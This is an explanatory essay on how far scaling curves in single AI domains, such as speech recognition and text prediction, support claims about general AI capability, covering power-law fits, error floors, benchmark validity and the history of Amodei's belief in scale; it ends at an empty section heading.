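# Extrapolating from one domain's scaling curves to claims about general AI capability

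## What a scaling curve shows, and what a general claim adds to it

Artificial intelligence systems usually get better when developers train them on more data, make them larger or use more computation to train or run them. In many areas the improvement follows a fairly smooth curve, which is tempting to extend. Researchers have plotted such progress in speech recognition, image recognition, translation, text prediction, programming and mathematics, and people inside and outside the field have repeatedly taken one such curve as evidence about AI in general. They usually draw conclusions about *general capability*, meaning competence across most kinds of intellectual work, including work the system was not trained or tested on. No single curve measures general capability, so a claim about it needs support beyond the curve.

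### What goes in and what comes out

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process in which the model makes mistakes on examples and an algorithm adjusts the connections to reduce those mistakes. The examples are the training data, such as recorded speech with transcripts, labelled photographs or plain text. Model size is the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in the model. Compute is the amount of calculation used in training. It grows roughly in proportion to model size multiplied by the amount of data, so a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data, takes about a hundred times the compute.

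Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand exam questions each marked right or wrong. Once the best systems score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer show which of them is better.

A scaling curve shows how a system's error or score changes with the amount of training data, model size or compute. To produce one, researchers might train four similar models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 hours of speech respectively, then test each on recordings that none of them was trained on.

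### The power law and its floor

One formula describes a great many of these curves:

error = a·n^(−b) + c

Here n is the input, a is the height of the curve above its floor when n = 1, and the exponent b sets how steeply the curve falls. The floor, c, is the irreducible error, which remains however large n becomes. When a formula like this fits well, researchers call the curve a scaling law. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) traces the formula's use for neural networks back to work by Cortes and colleagues in the early 1990s.

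If c is zero, the curve is a pure power law, so multiplying n by a fixed factor always cuts the error by the same proportion. If b is 0.2, for example, each doubling of n removes about 13% of the remaining error. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve is a straight line with slope −b.

Small differences in the exponent greatly change how much data is needed to reduce error. Hestness, Narang and colleagues made the first broad comparison across domains in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), and mostly found exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes about seven times as much data at an exponent of 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at 0.07.

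The error has a floor because some recordings are too garbled for any listener and some test labels are wrong, so even a perfect system would lose marks. When this floor, c, is above zero, the line on logarithmic axes flattens as the error approaches it.

A flat stretch, or plateau, means only that adding more of the input brings little or no gain, and the cause may be something other than the floor. Hestness and colleagues trained speech models of several sizes and saw one with 1.7 million parameters level off at around 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million kept improving until around 860 hours. These models stopped improving because they were too small to learn more from the audio. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, also found that in image and language tasks, increasing either data or model size helps until the other becomes the limit. A plateau in one input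 can therefore disappear when developers increase another.

Curves can also have breaks, points where the slope or direction changes. At very small scale a model may do no better than guessing, so the curve starts flat and turns downward later. Other curves fall, rise for a while and fall again. Caballero and colleagues trained small networks to add four-digit numbers and found that the error began to drop much faster once the training set reached about 415 examples. Their formula, which allows for breaks, predicted the rest of the curve only when they gave it results from runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, it needed results reaching as far as the break. They concluded that no existing method can extrapolate past a sharp break far enough beyond the data.

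### Two curves through the same four points

Suppose a scaling curve has no breaks, and a laboratory has measured percentage error at four scales, each double the last. Two formulas could describe the error at scale n. Curve A is 20·n^(−0.2), which has no floor, and curve B is 12·n^(−0.4025) + 8, which has a floor of 8%.

| n | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 17.4 | 17.1 |
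| 4 | 15.2 | 14.9 |
| 8 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Over the measured range, the curves never differ by more than about a third of a percentage point, which ordinary variation between training runs would hide. At a thousand times the scale of the smallest run, the error rate is 5% on Curve A and more than 8% on Curve B. At a million times the scale of the smallest run, the error is almost gone on Curve A, but on Curve B it stopped falling long before.

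Scaling laws that fit the same runs about equally well can give very different extrapolations. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) built a synthetic set of runs and looked for every scaling law that fitted it within 1% of the best possible score. At 300 times the measured range, two such laws gave estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss that differed by a factor of 74.6. On four sets of published runs, estimates from laws that fitted at least as well as the one the standard procedure chose differed by factors of 14 to 146, partly because the standard procedure had missed the best fit.

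Much of the uncertainty comes from estimating the floor, or irreducible error. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the same law to independent samples of 128 training runs each. The fits agreed near the data but diverged further out because their estimates of the floor varied widely. In a comparison of two language model designs, one was forecast to overtake the other eventually if each had its own floor, but never if they shared one. Omitting the floor does not solve the problem. For six models from the public Pythia series, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that doing so changes the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two.

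Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, simulated scaling curves with no irreducible error, using the typical design of 117 published curves, and fitted the standard formula to them. Depending on the shape of the curve, the fitted floor ranged from 1% to 98% of the error. A published estimate of irreducible error is therefore weak evidence that progress will stop at that level, and a published straight line is no better evidence that progress will continue.

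Extrapolation can still be useful. Rosenfeld predicted the error of full-size models on a standard image benchmark and a standard text benchmark from models with a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, and the predictions were off by less than 5% on average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly recommends fitting the law to small runs, then checking it against a larger run left out of the fit. Passing that test gives some reason to trust the law over that distance, but extending it a thousandfold needs a better argument.

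### Curves with dates on them

Many famous charts of AI progress plot performance against time. They show the best score of each year or, in more recent work, the length of software task that an AI agent can finish. These charts differ from scaling curves because developers change the data, compute, algorithms and budget all at once between one year's best system and the next.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, while the performance of AI chips per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply close to fivefold annual growth, so most of the growth in compute has come from larger budgets. A change of method can also alter the trend. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points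 a year since September 2024, when reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, arrived. The rate for models without reasoning training was 6 points a year.

Forecasters often estimate how much of a trend came from compute and credit the rest to better algorithms. But the gains credited to algorithms may also depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates, measured logarithmically, to changes whose benefit depends on scale. If that is right, a slowdown in spending would weaken the trend in two ways, because training runs would stop growing and improvements that help mainly in large runs would yield less. A straight line fitted against calendar time doesn't show this risk, because spending did not slow during the period it covers.

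### Four assumptions

Getting from a curve in one domain to a claim about general capability takes four assumptions:

1. The curve continues beyond the measured range.
2. The metric tracks the ability of interest.
3. Other domains behave alike.
4. The test tasks stand for real work.

A scaling curve and a general claim based on it can fail separately. For example, a company might train ever larger models on legal text and test them on multiple-choice questions about contracts. If the error falls along a clean power law, the company might announce that AI will soon do professional work of every kind.

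In one version of the story, the error levels off at about 8%, as on Curve B, because the answer key is wrong for one question in twelve. Extending the curve was the only mistake, since the questions are otherwise a fair measure of legal reasoning and a fair sample of what lawyers do, and models in medicine and engineering follow curves of the same shape.

In another case, the curve falls all the way to zero, but the examiners tended to make the correct option the longest, and the models have learned to pick long options. The tasks were realistic, since the questions came from real client files, but the score tracked the wrong thing. Social scientists say a test lacks construct validity when it does not measure the concept it is named for. This danger is common in AI research. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers often report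 benchmark results as if they were general abilities, for example by treating a good score on a mathematics test as "mathematical reasoning". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition at all. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, finds that model rankings agree as closely between tests labelled with different abilities as between tests that share a label. This could be because the labels mean little or because the abilities really do rise together, and the correlation alone cannot settle which.

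The company's legal models could become excellent because law has centuries of published judgments to learn from, while its nursing model barely improves with scale because nobody has written down what an experienced nurse notices on entering a room. In that case, the assumption that other domains behave like law would be false. Actual systems are also uneven, though less starkly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues called the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because the systems answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture.

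Last, suppose that every domain improves and the models truly can reason about any contract put in front of them. A law firm that buys one would still need its lawyers. Clients bring a dispute, half the papers and a deadline rather than a multiple-choice question, and much of the lawyer's job is finding out what the question is. The test scores would still lack what *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls predictive validity, the ability to predict performance in actual use.

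When an assumption fails, the general claim may still come true for reasons not reflected in the curve. So when we look back at a domain's later history, we have to judge separately whether the forecast was right and whether the curve was a good reason to believe it.

### Three claims that sound alike

"Scaling works" can mean at least three things, and a speaker may rely on a bolder meaning but defend only the modest one when challenged.

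The modest claim is that a method keeps improving with scale. It assumes only that the curve continues, often just a short way. The next doubling, from 8 to 16, lowers the error from 13.2 to 11.5 on Curve A and to 11.9 on Curve B, so a prediction of further improvement would be right on either curve.

A claim that AI will reach a given level by a given date needs much more support. Curve A reaches an error of 5% at n = 1,024, which is 128 times the largest run in the example. If n is compute, that would take about three years with fivefold annual growth, or seven years if compute only doubles each year. Curve B never reaches 5%. The forecast therefore depends on the error floor and future budgets as well as the method. If the promised level is something like "as good as a professional", it also depends on the metric and how realistic the test is.

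The claim that success in one domain implies success in others assumes that other domains behave the same way, and a curve from a single domain provides no evidence for that assumption. Better speech recognition shows that a method works for speech. Support for the wider conclusion has to come from measurements in other domains, or from an explanation of why the method should work on problems that have little in common with sound. Claims based on speech, images, translation, text, software or mathematics can all be tested by asking which of the four assumptions they needed and which of those held.

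## Speech recognition: from falling error rates to a general belief in scale

Speech recognition produced one of the first clear scaling curves in deep learning. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, says his belief in scale began there. In *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) described a system they had built at the Chinese search company Baidu to transcribe English and Mandarin.

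Earlier systems passed a recording through a chain of separate hand-built components for sounds, pronunciation and likely word sequences. Deep Speech 2 replaced most of that chain with a single neural network. The network took a spectrogram, which records a sound's energy at each frequency over time, and output letters or Chinese characters. A statistical model of ordinary text then helped choose between candidate spellings. Adapting the system from English to Mandarin took few changes beyond an output layer with about 6,000 characters.

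The team also split each training run across 8 or 16 graphics processors. A run that would have taken three to six weeks on one processor finished in three to five days, which made it practical to train the same network many times on different amounts of data.

### Error against hours of audio

Speech recognition researchers usually measure errors by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The Baidu team fixed the model at 68 million parameters, trained it on random samples of their English data, and tested each version on ordinary and noisy recordings.

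| Hours of labelled audio | Error, ordinary speech (%) | Error, noisy speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2 | 51.0 |
| 1,200 | 13.8 | 23.0 |
| 2,400 | 11.7 | 20.4 |
| 6,000 | 9.5 | 15.9 |
| 12,000 | 8.5 | 13.6 |

Amodei and colleagues reported a power law in which each tenfold increase in data cut the error rate by about 40%. From this they drew the modest and correct conclusion that speech systems would keep improving with more labelled audio.

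The error fell less steadily than their summary suggests. On ordinary speech, the first tenfold increase in training data cut the error by 53% and the second by 39%. A power law with a floor of 5.6% fits all five results to within 0.1 percentage points. Extended to 1.2 million hours, it gives an error of 6.0%, whereas a steady 39% cut for every tenfold increase gives 3.2%. The fixed model size probably explains some of the slowdown. In a separate comparison, the team increased the number of parameters from 18 million to 100 million, and the error on ordinary speech fell from 10.6% to 7.8%.

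They also suspected that variety mattered as much as volume. More speakers, rooms, background noises and microphones might help more than extra hours of similar audio, but they lacked the labels to test this.

### From speech to everything

Amodei came to Baidu from biology in November 2014, according to a 2025 profile in the newsletter Big Technology. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that his task was to build the best speech recogniser he could, and that he had plenty of data and processors. He tried adding layers, training for longer and feeding in new data, and saw very consistent patterns. He called this "beginner's luck" and said that a young academic, by contrast, has to invent something clever to get noticed. At first he assumed that the pattern held only for speech, or for one narrow class of models.

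Amodei's view widened between 2014 and 2017. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told him that models "just want to learn", and Amodei took this to mean the pattern he had seen was general. He then saw the same pattern in systems that played the video game Dota and in robotics. Many people regarded robotics as a counterexample, but Amodei thought robots merely lacked data, since performance followed the usual pattern within the data that existed.

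Amodei wrote the idea up as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he described to Patel in *Dario Amodei* (February 2026). The hypothesis was that clever new techniques matter little and about seven things matter a great deal. As he recalls them, the first five are the amount of raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that can keep driving improvement at any scale, such as predicting text or reaching a goal. The last two are normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network in a range where training stays stable.

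This is the claim, described above, that success in one domain carries over to others. The memo's argument depended on other domains behaving like the ones he had watched. Dota and robotics were some evidence of this, but two more domains are a small sample of intellectual work. As he describes it, the memo included no prediction of a particular level of ability by any date, so the argument needed no forecast of budgets. He made a dated forecast later, in the 2026 interview, when he gave 90% odds that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years.

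The list of ingredients also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. When scaling gives disappointing results in a domain, a believer can answer that the data were too narrow or the objective was wrong, as Amodei did about robotics. He may well have been right, but then the hypothesis yields a firm prediction only where all the ingredients are available, and someone has to judge in advance whether they are.

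A more basic objection is that people ask Amodei how he reasoned because he turned out to be right. The Deep Speech 2 paper had 33 other authors, who had the same table, and its published conclusion about data covered only speech systems. Amodei was not alone, since one of them, Greg Diamos, told Big Technology that the scaling laws were the most significant discovery he had seen in his life. But according to the same profile, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, still thought in 2025 that human-level AI needed further breakthroughs. Both had seen far more curves by then than Amodei had in 2017. Amodei told Patel that his obsession with scaling "may just have been random", and that he had been wrong about most things.

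The best reply is that the memo came before the large language models that seemed to confirm it. Amodei dates the memo to 2017, but he also says it came just after the release of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, which Big Technology dates to 2018. Both dates are earlier than GPT-2 and GPT-3, so he did not derive the idea from their success. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he dated the recognition of what are now called scaling laws to 2019 and 2020, when his group at OpenAI was measuring them for language models.

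An early date does not rule out selection bias, though. Many researchers held strong views about the route to general AI in 2017, and those who backed other routes are not asked about their memos. Amodei was also unsure at the time. He told Patel that in 2019 he put the chance at about 50%, which he thought was much higher than anyone else's estimate. A 50% bet that succeeds is some evidence of good judgement, but much weaker evidence that a speech curve is a sound basis for such bets.

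### Human parity on the telephone

Speech researchers, meanwhile, had a narrower goal. Since the 1990s they had tested systems on Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic. A companion set, CallHome, contains more casual conversations between friends and relatives.

In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) at Microsoft reported that their system made slightly fewer errors than professional transcribers on both the Switchboard and CallHome test sets. Researchers usually cited a human error rate of 4%, but that figure came from a "personal communication" that nobody could trace. So Xiong and colleagues included the test recordings in the weekly workload of a commercial transcription firm, where one person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the transcript.

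Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM doubted the result and hired their own transcribers. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), three people who knew the official transcription guidelines listened to each recording three or four times, and a senior colleague then checked their work.

| Word error rate (%) | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft system | 5.8 | 11.0 |
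| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| IBM system | 5.5 | 10.3 |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1 | 6.8 |

Microsoft's system made about twenty fewer errors than the human transcribers on Switchboard, a test of 21,400 words. It had no lead over IBM's best transcriber, and on CallHome the machines made about 50% more errors than that person did. "Human parity" therefore depended on how carefully the human transcribers worked. Microsoft's comparison was fair for a company deciding whether to replace an ordinary transcription service, but it did not show that machines could recognize speech as well as people.

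Saon and colleagues also found that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. CallHome was the better guide to how a system would perform on new material, because its style of talk differed from most of the training calls, and the gap there was wide.

### Other voices and other rooms

The Baidu team had already seen how much recording conditions mattered. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe the same clips as Deep Speech 2. On clear recordings of people reading aloud, the system made fewer errors than the workers on three of four test sets. On speech recorded in buses, cafés and streets, it got 21.8% of words wrong, compared with 11.8% for the workers. With European speakers whose first language was not English, the figures were 17.6% for the system and 12.8%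 for the workers.

In 2020 a Stanford team that included Koenecke tested five leading commercial speech recognisers, including Microsoft's and IBM's, on interviews with Black and white Americans matched by age and gender. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it to the part of the systems that interprets sound. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the systems got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of the samples from Black speakers, compared with fewer than 2% of those from white speakers. The team recommended training on more varied speech, including African American Vernacular English.

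Two years later, OpenAI showed how much varied training data could improve speech recognition. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio that people had posted online with transcripts, in many languages and recording conditions. They then tested it on datasets without first training it on those datasets' training portions. They compared it with wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser tuned on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook readings.

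| Word error rate (%) | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Clear audiobook readings (LibriSpeech) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Telephone calls (Switchboard) | 28.3 | 13.8 |
| Interviews with African American speakers | 35.6 | 16.2 |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 37.0 | 16.9 |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 67.6 | 36.4 |

The two systems tied on LibriSpeech's audiobooks, yet Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average across thirteen other test sets. Radford and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that a LibriSpeech score measures different things in people and machines. A person transcribing a clip has usually never studied LibriSpeech, so the score reflects a general ability to understand speech. When a machine has trained on hundreds of hours from the same collection, its score reflects how well it knows that collection.

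Whisper's 13.8% error rate on Switchboard supports their explanation. It is more than double the rates Microsoft and IBM reported in 2016 and 2017 for systems trained on such calls. The scoring rules differ somewhat, but not enough to suggest that Whisper was the weaker recogniser overall.

### Which assumptions held

People who assumed the curve would continue predicted later progress better than Baidu's researchers did. In 2015 those researchers suspected that a general system had little room left to improve on clear read speech, where they had reached an error rate of 5.3% on LibriSpeech. By 2021 the best result was 1.4%. Researchers achieved this partly by having systems learn first from audio without transcripts. Because the method changed, the later progress is a trend over time and does not extend the Deep Speech 2 curve.

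Where researchers did keep adding labelled audio, the gains shrank. Radford and colleagues trained a mid-sized Whisper model on samples of their data. Its error rate on English fell from 30.5% at 3,400 hours to 14.4% at 13,600 hours and 10.9% at 54,500 hours, but only to 9.9% with the full 681,000 hours. Baidu's rule of thumb would have predicted about 6% with the full data. They suggested that the models might have been too small or trained too briefly, that English might already have been close to human accuracy, or that adding data might have been close to no longer helping. On 25 varied recordings, professional transcribers working without software beat Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point, which fits the idea that there was little room left to improve.

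*OWLS* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate these explanations. The researchers trained 13 multilingual speech models with between 250 million and 18 billion parameters. Average error on six English test sets fell from 12.1% to 6.3% as the models grew from 250 million to 9 billion parameters, so model size had been one limit. The variety of the audio was another. In a 1-billion-parameter model, adding audio from the same sources soon stopped helping in several languages, including Korean, Polish and Dutch, but adding 180,000 hours from a new source sharply reduced errors in those languages. This is good support for the Baidu team's untested guess about variety, and it means that a curve drawn against hours alone omits the effect of variety.

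Recent error rates are lower still on familiar material. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025; updated March 2026) lists a best average error of 5.4% on short English clips, compared with 7.4% for a later version of Whisper. On longer recordings, the best system reaches 7.3%. A 1-billion-parameter IBM model beats an earlier IBM model with 8 billion, so size alone does not decide the ranking. Six of the top ten systems produce their transcripts with a language model already trained on text, so speech recognition has benefited from progress in another domain. On a separate index, the Chinese company StepFun reached 1.7% in September 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026).

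Word error rate has become less useful as a metric as error rates have fallen. It counts a missed "the" the same as a wrong digit in an account number. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, describe a test built from workplace recordings full of email addresses, file paths and phone numbers. Two models had nearly the same word error rate, about 10%, but one preserved 87% of these values and the other 79%. Word error rate tracks transcription ability when systems are far apart, but it is a poor guide for a bank choosing between two good ones.

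Test recordings represent real use better for some speakers than for others. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* presents an open model for children's speech that makes roughly half the errors of the leading open alternatives. The model still gets about 31% of words wrong at ages three and four, compared with 5% from age twelve. In November 2026, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) announced test sets for two accents that the public rankings had lacked. Of the assumptions about speech itself, the assumption that test recordings represent real use has failed most often, because the field spent years testing systems on clear readings and on callers whose voices were already in the training data.

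None of these results is evidence about whether other domains behave like speech. Hestness, Narang and colleagues studied that question at Baidu in 2017, two years after Narang worked on Deep Speech 2.

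## The same curve shape in several domains, 2017 to 2020

Hestness and colleagues measured how error falls with more training data in translation, text prediction, image classification and speech recognition. In each domain they took a leading network design and a large dataset, shuffled the data and cut it into shards, each about twice the size of the one before. The largest shard was typically 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. The image shards ranged from one photograph per category to 800.

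Because the error of a fixed-size network levels off as training data grows, the team looked for the network size and settings that gave the lowest error for each shard on a fixed set of test examples, then joined these results into a single curve. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

| Domain | Quantity measured | Exponent | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, German to English | Word pieces wrong | 0.128 | 225 times as much |
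| Text prediction, word by word | Loss | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |
| Text prediction, character by character | Loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Images | First guess wrong | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Images | All of the top five guesses wrong | 0.488 | 4 times |
| Speech | Characters wrong | 0.299 | 10 times |

The last column ignores any floor, and its rows are not directly comparable because they measure different quantities. The two image rows describe the same networks and photographs, but the exponent changes by more than half when the scoring rule changes. Halving a language model's loss is also a much bigger step than halving an error rate. A loss of 4 per word is equivalent to choosing among about 55 equally likely words, and a loss of 2 to choosing among about 7. Nobody can predict every word a stranger will write, so some of the loss will remain however much text a developer collects, and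 halving the total may be impossible.

Text prediction had the shallowest curves in the study, but it later produced the most general AI systems. Someone using steepness in 2017 to predict which domain would do so would have picked images or speech. An exponent measures how quickly extra data reduces one kind of error, not how much a system has to learn to reduce it.

The lines were also less straight than the table suggests. On the largest shards, error tended to drift above the trend. For text prediction, the team treated the drift as a sign of poor tuning, adjusted the training settings and usually recovered much of the gap. That was reasonable, because tuning can only reveal a lower error that the network could already reach. But researchers who stop tuning once their results meet the line will make it look straighter than it is. The translation exponent is a projection, and the largest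 runs did worse than it predicted.

### Guessing, steady progress and the floor

Hestness and colleagues divided a typical curve into three regions: guessing, the power law, and the flattening near the irreducible error. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, their image networks were still in the guessing region and got nearly everything wrong, as expected by chance with 1,000 categories.

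The team reached the last region only on toy problems, because in real applications they ran out of data, memory or time first. A later experiment in Rosenfeld's thesis shows why a flat stretch would have been hard to interpret anyway. He trained one network to classify small photographs, used it to label a second set, and trained other networks on those labels. The larger ones could in principle have copied the first network perfectly, so the irreducible error was zero, but their error levelled off well above that.

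The flat start can mislead in the other direction. Hestness and colleagues found that badly tuned networks sometimes did no better than guessing, even with enough data to improve steadily. A researcher who stopped there would conclude that scale did not help.

Better designs moved the curves down without making them steeper. Error fell with almost the same exponent for two quite different kinds of word-prediction network, and the same was true of two kinds of speech recogniser. Changing the training algorithm lowered the loss on character prediction by about 5% at every dataset size. That curve is so shallow that achieving the same reduction by adding data would take about 70% more of it, whereas a 5% reduction on the speech curve would take less than 20% more. A modest improvement in method can therefore save a great deal of data in the domains where adding data helps least.

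The team reported that they knew of nothing that changed an exponent. However, they had compared different kinds of network only in word prediction and speech, which is weak evidence for a general rule. Earlier theory suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would give far steeper curves than the ones they found for text, so they thought that finding a way to steepen the curves could bring immense gains, especially for language.

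### Forecasting large runs from small ones

A curve drawn through finished runs is a description. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, tried to forecast runs that their formula had not seen. This is the work behind the predictions in Rosenfeld's thesis mentioned earlier. They wrote error as a function of the amount of data, n, and the size of the model, m:

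error ≈ a·n^(−α) + b·m^(−β) + c

The formula has separate power laws for data size and model size, and c sets the error that remains however large both get. A further adjustment makes the error level off at the rate expected from random guessing when the data or the model is very small. The team fitted the formula separately to six image datasets and three text datasets.

Hestness and colleagues had to search for a good network at every scale. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead fixed a rule for enlarging the network in advance and did no tuning on the large runs, which made the test fair. Their predictions were off by an average of 4.5% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 0.5% on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The largest run used about 128 times as much compute as the largest run in the fitted data.

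The forecasts were poor where the small runs scored barely above chance, as they did on datasets of aircraft, textures and human actions. Such runs contain almost no information about the slope of the curve at larger scales. This limits forecasts of new abilities, because current systems hardly show them.

The fitted exponents for data were 0.75 on ImageNet and 0.74 on WikiText-103, whereas Hestness and colleagues had found an exponent for images nearly five times the one for words. Different text collections and networks explain part of this, but the formula matters too. It separates out the effect of model size and subtracts an error floor, which for ImageNet is about 19% of images. The translation experiments at Baidu show the same sensitivity. Two networks of fixed size had exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 when fitted with a floor, compared with 0.128 for the best networks fitted without one.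 An exponent depends on the formula and the experimental design as well as the domain, so even the claim that text has the shallowest curve holds only for one way of fitting the data.

### Images, video and mathematics

Both teams used different network designs for different domains. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues used the Transformer, the design on which most language models are built, for every domain. Amodei, a co-author at OpenAI, had argued for a broad study of this kind, according to the paper's list of contributions. The study directly tested his belief that the pattern he had seen in speech was general.

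Every model learned to predict the next piece of a sequence from the pieces before it. The pieces were colour values in a photograph, coded patches of a video, or characters in the answer to a mathematics problem. Some models handled pictures and their captions together. In each case, a power law plus a floor fitted the loss well, and often very precisely.

The exponents again varied widely. When the researchers shrank the same photographs to 8 by 8, 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels, the exponents for model size were 0.24, 0.22 and 0.13, so there is evidently no single exponent for vision. The exponent was 0.24 for video, 0.16 for mathematics and, in earlier OpenAI work, 0.07 for ordinary text.

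The best model size for a given compute budget grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.7 in every domain, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times as large on about twice the data. This consistency surprised the researchers, and it is the paper's best evidence that the domains share something deeper than the shape of a curve. However, they used nearly the same network and training method throughout, which could also explain why the exponent barely changed.

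They also found that their trends could not all continue. The curve for data sets a limit on how low the loss can go with a given amount of data, and the curve for compute, if extended, eventually passes below that limit. Straight lines with different slopes must cross, so at least one of the trends has to bend at or before the crossing. Changing the exponent for model size by 5% moved the crossing a long way, so the paper could show that a break was coming but not where it would happen.

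Two further experiments bear on whether loss tracks ability. In the first, the team took pixel-prediction models and then trained them to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. Classification kept improving with model size along its own power law, even after the pixel loss had almost reached its floor. The last small reductions in pixel loss apparently reflected much of what a classifier needs, so a developer watching only the pixel curve would have stopped increasing model size too early.

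The mathematics experiment was less encouraging. A program generated problems in algebra, arithmetic, calculus and other topics at set levels of difficulty, and the researchers tested the models on harder problems than they had trained on. Larger models did better, but a large and a small model with the same loss on the training problems did about equally well on the harder ones, so size gave no extra ability to generalize to harder problems. The researchers also left two kinds of probability problem out of the main curves, because larger models had a worse loss on them than some smaller models and these problems would have dominated the trend.

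Mathematics is also a useful check on the floor, because each problem has one right answer and a perfect solver would have zero loss. The fits still gave floors of 0.28 for model size and 0.14 for compute. These floors may reflect how far this kind of training lets a model generalize beyond the problems it has seen, but they cannot reflect ambiguity in the answers.

### From a shared shape to a shared future

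The researchers mostly drew narrow conclusions. Hestness and colleagues wrote that larger datasets and models would probably bring predictable gains in many real applications, and advised readers to use the curves to find faults, set accuracy targets and plan hardware. They suspected the structure of each problem determined the exponent of its curve. Rosenfeld and colleagues offered their formula as a design tool and hoped someone would explain it.

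Henighan and colleagues went further, arguing that reductions in loss bring practical abilities, and the ImageNet result fairly supported this. They also conjectured that "perhaps many capabilities simply lie on a spectrum" which greater scale steadily unlocks. People have since used the word "scaling" more loosely. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) observes that clear laws exist only for loss on a fixed kind of training data, while the AI industry has applied the word in turn to parameters, data quality, reasoning training and the length of a model's reasoning.

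Extremely simple learners also follow power laws, so the shared curve shape of text prediction and image recognition doesn't show that scale will eventually do the same for both. In an appendix, Hestness and colleagues analysed a program that estimates the probability of heads by counting coin flips. For a fair coin, its average error after i flips is about 1/√(2πi), which is a power law with an exponent of 0.5. After 100 flips the estimate is off by about 4 percentage points, and after 10,000 by about 0.4. This curve is steeper than almost every curve in the table above, but the program can only estimate the bias of a coin, however many flips it counts.

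Neural networks can also follow clean power laws on tasks with no meaning. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) trained networks to imitate other networks with random weights, and the error fell along straight lines on logarithmic axes.

Henighan and colleagues almost reached the limit of one scaling curve. Their models with about a billion parameters were nearly perfect predictors of photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. Further scaling could improve them only slightly in that domain, and this near-perfect performance was specific to modeling very small images.

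The same paper gives evidence that the method is versatile, since one design learned images, video and mathematics. But the researchers trained a separate model for each domain, and the video model could not solve equations. General capability, as defined at the start, is a property of a system, so the method's versatility doesn't show that any of these models had it.

The choice of domains also limits the evidence. Hestness and colleagues needed datasets so large that even a hundredth or a thousandth of each would be useful, and an error that a computer could score. Translation and speech recognition meet both requirements, but a great deal of skilled work does not. Among domains that do, one domain's curve was a good guide to the shape of another's but a poor guide to its slope. These studies provide almost no evidence about work outside that group.

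### Two theories of why power laws are common

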